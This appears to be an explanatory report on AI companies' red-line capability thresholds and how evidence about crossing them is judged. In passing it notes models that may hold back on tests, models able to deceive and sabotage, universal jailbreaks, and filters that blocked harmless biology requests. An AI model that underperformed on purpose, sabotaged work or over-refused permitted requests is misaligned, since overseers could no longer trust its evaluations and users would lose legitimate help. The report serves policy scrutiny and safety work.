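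Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time people need rises from 2 minutes to 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

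Models also tend to do worse on ordinary work than on tidy test tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models some of Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

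One alternative is to measure uplift in research directly, as the biology trial did for laboratory work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure is closer to what a red line on AI research is about, but the pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models with each other, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

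### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If single benchmarks wear out, one solution is to join many of them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*ᵦ [*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ])

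*C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*ᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*ᵦ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. These values are not known in advance, so a computer finds the ones that best fit all the observed scores at once. This is possible because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks.

Two hypothetical benchmarks show how this deals with saturation. Both have an *α* of 0.2, but one has a difficulty of 140 and the other 155.

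| Model's index value | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The easier test separates the two weaker models well but barely separates the models at 150 and 160. The harder test does the reverse. Since the model at 150 gets an informative score on both, its results can be used to put the two tests on one scale. Real benchmarks overlap in much the same way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school-level mathematics problems and 1% on the mock contest. GPT-5 scored 91% on the contest but only 27% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

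Epoch AI's index separates models that score almost the same on a saturated test. GPT-4 and Grok 4 are only five percentage points apart on WMDP's biology questions, but about 20 points apart on the index. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 20 points would be about four doublings. Combining tests also reduces the effect of a leak of one test's questions, but it doesn't help if developers train for many of the tests.

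But no value on the index is defined as dangerous. Epoch AI chose the scale for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. It can convert a value of 160 back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but the same questions remain about what a model with those scores could help someone do.

A developer could try to find the score at which models become dangerous by running a trial like Hong and colleagues' with a model that scores 150 and seeing whether novices succeed. The result might not hold for another model with the same score, which could be better at mathematics and programming but worse at biology. A specialised model might be dangerous at a much lower score, since Epoch AI warns that such models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. The index has separate versions for mathematics,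 software engineering and cybersecurity, which reduce this problem for hacking but don't establish how much hacking ability is too much.

The index is better suited to measuring how fast capabilities are advancing, because a change in its slope is meaningful even when its level is not. Anthropic's version, the AECI, appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

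That figure warrants caution for two reasons. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress had sped up mainly on metrics for programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Progress elsewhere may be slower. Also, although METR could share its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check how METR reached them.

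### What a low score can rule out

A low score on a dangerous-capability benchmark is more informative than a high one. A model that can't work out why a virology experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through one, so a low score shows that the model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score shows only that the model has this knowledge, and an attacker would also need materials, manual skill and the ability to spot a wrong answer.

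A low benchmark score can change a developer's estimate of danger much more than a high one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Suppose also that 95% of models with that ability would beat experts on a virology test, but so would 60% of models without it. If the model fails to beat the experts, the chance that it has the ability falls from 30% to about 5%. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 40%.

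A low score is less reassuring when elicitation is poor. If careless testing, or a model that holds back, means that 35% of dangerous models and 50% of the others would score below the experts, then a low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 23%. A developer that wants to use a benchmark to rule out dangerous capability therefore has to show how hard it tried to get a high score.

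Frontier models do so well on the virology test that it can no longer rule out much dangerous capability in them. It may still do so cheaply for smaller or weaker models. The AI research tests that models still fail call for judgment, and those failures are some evidence that models can't yet replace human researchers. That evidence may not last, given how far METR's ratings for designing tests have risen in a year.

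## How are red-line capability thresholds written?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their main triggers in words and let their staff choose the tests. A fully specified red line has four parts: something the model can do, a person who might use it for that, a baseline for judging how much the model helps, and a safety measure that follows. The companies define these parts differently and sometimes omit one, so a model can cross one company's line without crossing another's.

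### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each field it tracks, High and Critical. OpenAI reserves Critical for kinds of threat with no ready precedent.

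| Threshold | What the model can do | Imagined user | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help someone make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | Someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None stated | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, security against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Take the place of a world-leading specialist, from design to dissemination | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and policy proposals for governments |
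| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | A "novice" with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself | An expert, or nobody | None in the definition | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

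The two lower thresholds look similar, but only OpenAI's specifies a baseline. A tester applying Anthropic's could compare the model's help with that of a search engine, a university library or last year's models, and each comparison could give a different answer. Where the companies specify a baseline, they tie it to a particular year, so it doesn't change as rivals release new models.

Anthropic is much more exact about novel weapons. Its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Without the model's help, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the higher threshold was about help to "moderately resourced state programs". Both thresholds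 in that version also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the current ones leave out.

The choice of user affects what evidence can show that a model has crossed a threshold. A trial with undergraduates, like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides direct evidence about the lower thresholds. To test a threshold for novel weapons, researchers would have to compare well-funded teams that have the model with similar teams that have a world-class specialist, and nobody can recruit enough of either for a randomised trial. OpenAI's second condition for Critical involves no user, because the model operates the laboratory equipment itself.

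The user described in a threshold also determines how strong the safeguards need to be, since a safeguard can be judged by whether it would stop that person. This is the main advantage of tying a threshold to a threat. Against people with a science degree, Anthropic recommends filters that are hard to get round and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Against well-funded teams, it recommends much stronger security, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND.

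The same reasoning can loosen a requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for known weapons did not have to keep out sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft.

### Acceleration of AI research

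Automated AI research isn't harmful by itself, but Anthropic has a threshold for it because it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The other is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

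"Doubling" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use 3 times as much computation each year and also make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. The two gains multiply:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Doubling the rate of progress requires the whole 81-fold scale-up in a single year, far more than the 18-fold scale-up that comes from doubling the annual factor of 9.

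In this example, better algorithms might have to supply most of the gain, because AI can probably improve software faster than anyone can build data centres. If computation still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic also warns against confusing this threshold with a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

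In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if other sources of progress ran out and AI tools made up the difference, keeping overall progress constant, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI progress keeps driving further AI progress. That is a reasonable thing to watch for, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the second condition. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

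OpenAI sets its High level at a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model reaches Critical if it either acts as a superhuman research scientist or produces a new generation of models, with an improvement like that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

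OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal rate is much higher than Anthropic's, which is twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, so a year at five times that rate would bring 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but a company could reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. OpenAI's response is stricter, since it has promised to halt development at its threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

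The two companies also differ on timing. OpenAI calls its speed condition a lagging indicator because the evidence arrives only after months of faster progress. Anthropic counts a doubling that it "observes or expects". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declares the threshold met on the basis of expected future models.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceive well enough that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A developer can cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more authority inside the company.

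### The same hacking ability under two wordings

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates two conditions, either of which puts a model at the Critical level. The first is that the model can, with no human involved, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a user, a baseline or an amount of damage. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

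Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its red lines "critical capability levels". In version 3.1, these mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. They cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the hacking level if it gave enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

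A model that can find and exploit new flaws in dozens of well-defended systems, including browsers, operating systems and the software that runs power stations, meets OpenAI's first condition. But it may add too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's level if the makers of those systems already use similar models to find and fix flaws within days, and the few groups able to turn such a flaw into a major attack already have plenty of others to use.

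Conversely, a model could do severe additional harm without meeting either of OpenAI's conditions for Critical. For example, it could find no new software flaws but let thousands of unskilled criminals extort hospitals through known ones. Such a model might still reach OpenAI's High level, which covers models that remove the bottlenecks limiting the scale of attacks.

OpenAI's wording is easier to test, since an attack on a browser in a laboratory either works or fails. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the harm people care about. But the company's staff have to make estimates about attackers, defenders and damage before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold, and each estimate gives them room to reach a convenient answer. Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed continuing assessment.

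Even a clear description of a threshold is incomplete if the company hasn't decided what to do when a model reaches it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities beyond the halt. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it declared in the same post that the model's new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had by then delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until new security requirements were in place, so reaching the threshold did have consequences. But outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

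OpenAI is likely to change these definitions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of that framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Yellow lines and early preparation

Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer needs some warning before a model crosses a red line. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have an alert threshold, a result suggesting that the model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields. OpenAI's High level for AI research serves a similar purpose, because by the time a model reaches it,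 OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at Critical.

It is hard to decide how far below the red line a warning should come. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a fixed sixfold buffer. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a specific buffer size.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a checkpoint based on tasks instead. If a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider both of its AI research thresholds ruled out. METR's time horizons for frontier models have since gone well past eight hours, so this checkpoint no longer rules out much.

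When a test stops working in this way, staff can replace it and keep the red line. This is partly why, in 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

The threshold descriptions have changed over time. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the level of autonomous replication and adaptation it had first described did not require stronger safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. In 2026, it revised its AI research threshold in April and July, and its novel weapons threshold in May. Some of these changes made the wording more precise. But a company that can revise a threshold as its models approach it could also raise it so that they don't cross it.

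In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, put warnings at the centre of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025. A red line marks an intolerable danger, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continued monitoring |
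| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The laboratory tests models in each area of risk to decide which zone they belong in. Besides a model's capability, it considers the setting in which people will use the model and where the threat comes from.

Benchmarks are better suited to yellow lines than to red ones. A false alarm at a yellow line leads to some unnecessary testing and caution, which is a small drawback for an inexpensive, repeatable warning. But the warning stops being useful if nobody raises the threshold score as models improve.

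### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready did not depend on what other companies did. The promise dated from the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, kept capability thresholds but split the response to each into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second part consists of recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

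Anthropic's plan for itself differs little from its industry recommendation for known weapons, where it expects to keep meeting the recommendation, but the difference is much larger for AI research. For AI research, its own plan includes ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work, AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal the model to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. A company could take all the measures listed in Anthropic's own plan and still be unable to make that argument.

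Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

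This argument is persuasive when a less careful rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, but much weaker when Anthropic is ahead. The policy partly accounts for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary.

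Both promises are narrow. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold, so a model that crosses only a weapons threshold triggers neither. Both also require strong evidence about competitors' secret work, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

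GovAI worries that other companies will use the change to justify weakening their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have made the race it fears more likely. GovAI also sees a case for companies being honest about their constraints. A promise to stop is worth little if the company would abandon it once a competitor pulled ahead, and it may mislead governments into thinking they don't need to act.

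Anthropic added some obligations in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals pose much of the same risk. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. These rules make it easier to see why Anthropic went ahead but do less to stop it, because a critic who finds its safeguards inadequate can no longer point to a general promise to pause.

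## How does a company decide that a model has crossed a red line?

Companies that define their red lines in words still have to choose what evidence would show that a model has crossed one. Before a release, staff run tests, ask experts to grade the results, and then interpret the grades themselves. Companies publish the outcome in a system card alongside the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months that covers its models as a group. Both kinds of document combine measurement and judgment, and the decision usually depends on the judgment.

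### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety and security standard, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed the red line for weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the line. In one of its tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans of those who had Opus 4 about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet. It takes judgment to decide whether that difference amounts to "significant" help, and whether a good plan on paper would lead to a working weapon.

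OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run software by itself. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, though it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies required evidence that their models were safe, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. Those safeguards may have been unnecessary. The laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, found no significant benefit to novices from that summer's models, though a modest benefit remained possible. If so, the error led only to some filters and tighter security, and both companies still released their products.

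Anthropic had also just made its own security standard slightly easier to meet. An amendment removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, and according to Anthropic's list of policy changes it took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Opus 4. The change may well have been right, but a company that relaxes a standard shortly before having to meet it can expect some suspicion.

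### The higher weapons threshold

By autumn 2026, the harder question was whether a model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which covers known weapons. In November, it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons and requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist.

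Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of an exercise behind the second finding. Participants had 16 hours to write a research report with the help of Mythos 5.2. Some worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on a problem involving rare earths. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. Most participants (13 of 16 on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on the rare earths problem) said they could not have finished in time without the model.

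The reports were much less impressive. None scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at identifying what was novel and which technical details mattered.

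Every number here except the time limit is a personal judgment. Nobody tried to carry out the plans in a laboratory, and the 15 days are a guess about work that nobody did. The conclusion is still reasonable, because specialists are valuable largely for knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, and the model was weak at that. The same figures are less informative about the lower threshold. A model that saves experts more than a week can plausibly help a science graduate with a known weapon, but the exercise included neither science graduates nor known weapons.

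Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold. He objects that the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides by feel, without making clear what number would have been too high. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump before it happened. Each model does modestly better than the last, so each result looks like a small step from something already acceptable. If someone then finds a way around the failures that hold the models back, a model could become far more useful to an attacker than its score suggested.

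A test run once, before release, cannot easily answer this objection because it cannot include techniques invented later. Anthropic could repeat the exercise on released models, using the best methods known at the time. It could also set in advance a feasibility score, say 5 out of 10, at which it would start preparing the stronger safeguards.

### When the AI research tests ran out

A rule-out test works only while models fail it. The LessWrong page *wunan's shortform* relays a complaint that, according to one Claude system card, all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation, and that the company had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. The tests are much easier than the work of a research department, so a model that passes all of them could be on either side of the red line.

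In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the dangers of a model with goals of its own and what it had done about them. As a precaution, like the one it took in biology, Anthropic chose to do much of this before any crossing, by writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

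Anthropic partly replaced its tests with a staff survey, which it used in its February risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found it unconvincing because the survey had too few respondents, too coarse a choice of answers and problematic framing, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers.

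On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the red line. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also relied substantially on unpublished material, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outsider could therefore agree with the conclusion but find the published case for it inadequate.

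### Mythos Preview and the missing exponent

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a much closer call. By then Anthropic was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and its evidence came from the slope of its capability index, interviews and another staff survey. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* goes through all three.

The estimated acceleration depends on which model is chosen as the start of the faster trend. If it is Opus 4.5, Anthropic's index rose by 15.5 points a year before that model and 28.8 points a year afterwards, which is 1.86 times as fast. If it is Opus 4.6, the index rose by 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 afterwards, which is 4.28 times as fast. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which was released only two months after Opus 4.6.

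Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details were sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend, which is consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-off jump.

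But a model that humans built without AI may still speed up the work on its successors. To estimate this, Anthropic ran an informal poll on Slack, and 130 technical staff responded. On average, they thought Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be with no AI at all. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI tools if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

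Anthropic did not take 4 as its estimate of overall progress. Experiments also need computing power, so faster researchers spend more of their time waiting. It put the effect on overall progress below 2 and estimated that a doubling would require staff to be roughly ten times more productive again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started from the same 4 and got 1.75, close to the threshold. A simple formula shows how they can differ so much:

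progress multiplier = (staff speed-up)ᵉ

The exponent *e* measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If *e* were 1, doubling their output would double progress, and if it were 0, their output would make no difference. Greenblatt's estimate corresponds to an *e* of about 0.40, and Anthropic's to about 0.19.

| | *e* = 0.19 (from Anthropic's estimate) | *e* = 0.40 (from Greenblatt's estimate) |
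|---|---|---|
| Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| Progress if staff are 12 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | 40 times | 5.6 times |

The table includes a row for 12 because that was the average answer in similar polls in October. At that point, AI was still well short of doubling progress under Anthropic's exponent but had easily passed that mark under Greenblatt's. Better surveys would not settle this, because the disagreement is about *e*, which nobody has measured well.

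Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it also requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers were therefore more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree with him.

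### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

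They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

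A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers of the public version would have guessed that Anthropic was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

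METR's broader assessment, published on 5 November, gave the headline figure of about twice the earlier rate. Several different numbers lie behind it:

| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

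The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Without them, one could still see Mythos Preview as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the low figure misleading. Or earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress before October 2025, which would make the later progress look too fast. The second explanation matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without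 much help from AI, so a doubling from an unusually slow period would not be enough.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus. METR also warned that progress might have doubled only on well-specified tasks, where a computer or a model can grade the result.

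In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was giving her own view. To check whether the claim was believable, she worked backwards from a doubling of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double progress. If experiments depend equally on computing power and researchers' labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so she put the speed-up needed by now at perhaps 10 times. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported in October. But the staff polls were emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

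Outsiders can't do much better, because of Anthropic's redactions. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If so, publishing them could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. That is a good reason not to publish them, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

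### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within days of the assessment. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its business risks in a prospectus, and Zinner compared the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

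The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company. Mowshowitz still objected strongly to the finding on Mythos 5.2, which came only days after METR's estimate. The confusion comes partly from applying a threshold about the pace of research to individual models. A model can be a small improvement on its predecessor even when such improvements are arriving twice as fast as before.

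Anthropic had good reason to take expected progress into account, since benchmark trends lag behind the research. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not discuss them. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

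For several months before this, nobody could show whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The central estimate was just below 2, with plausible values on both sides, so the result depended on what the company did when in doubt. In 2025 Anthropic had treated doubt about biological weapons as a reason to apply the safeguards, but in August 2026 it treated doubt about AI research as a reason to tell the public that it was still below 2.

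### What a crossing costs

The burden of the safeguards is a likely reason for the difference. Biology safeguards are a nuisance, but a company can tolerate them. Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 because its filters were stopping too many harmless ones, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

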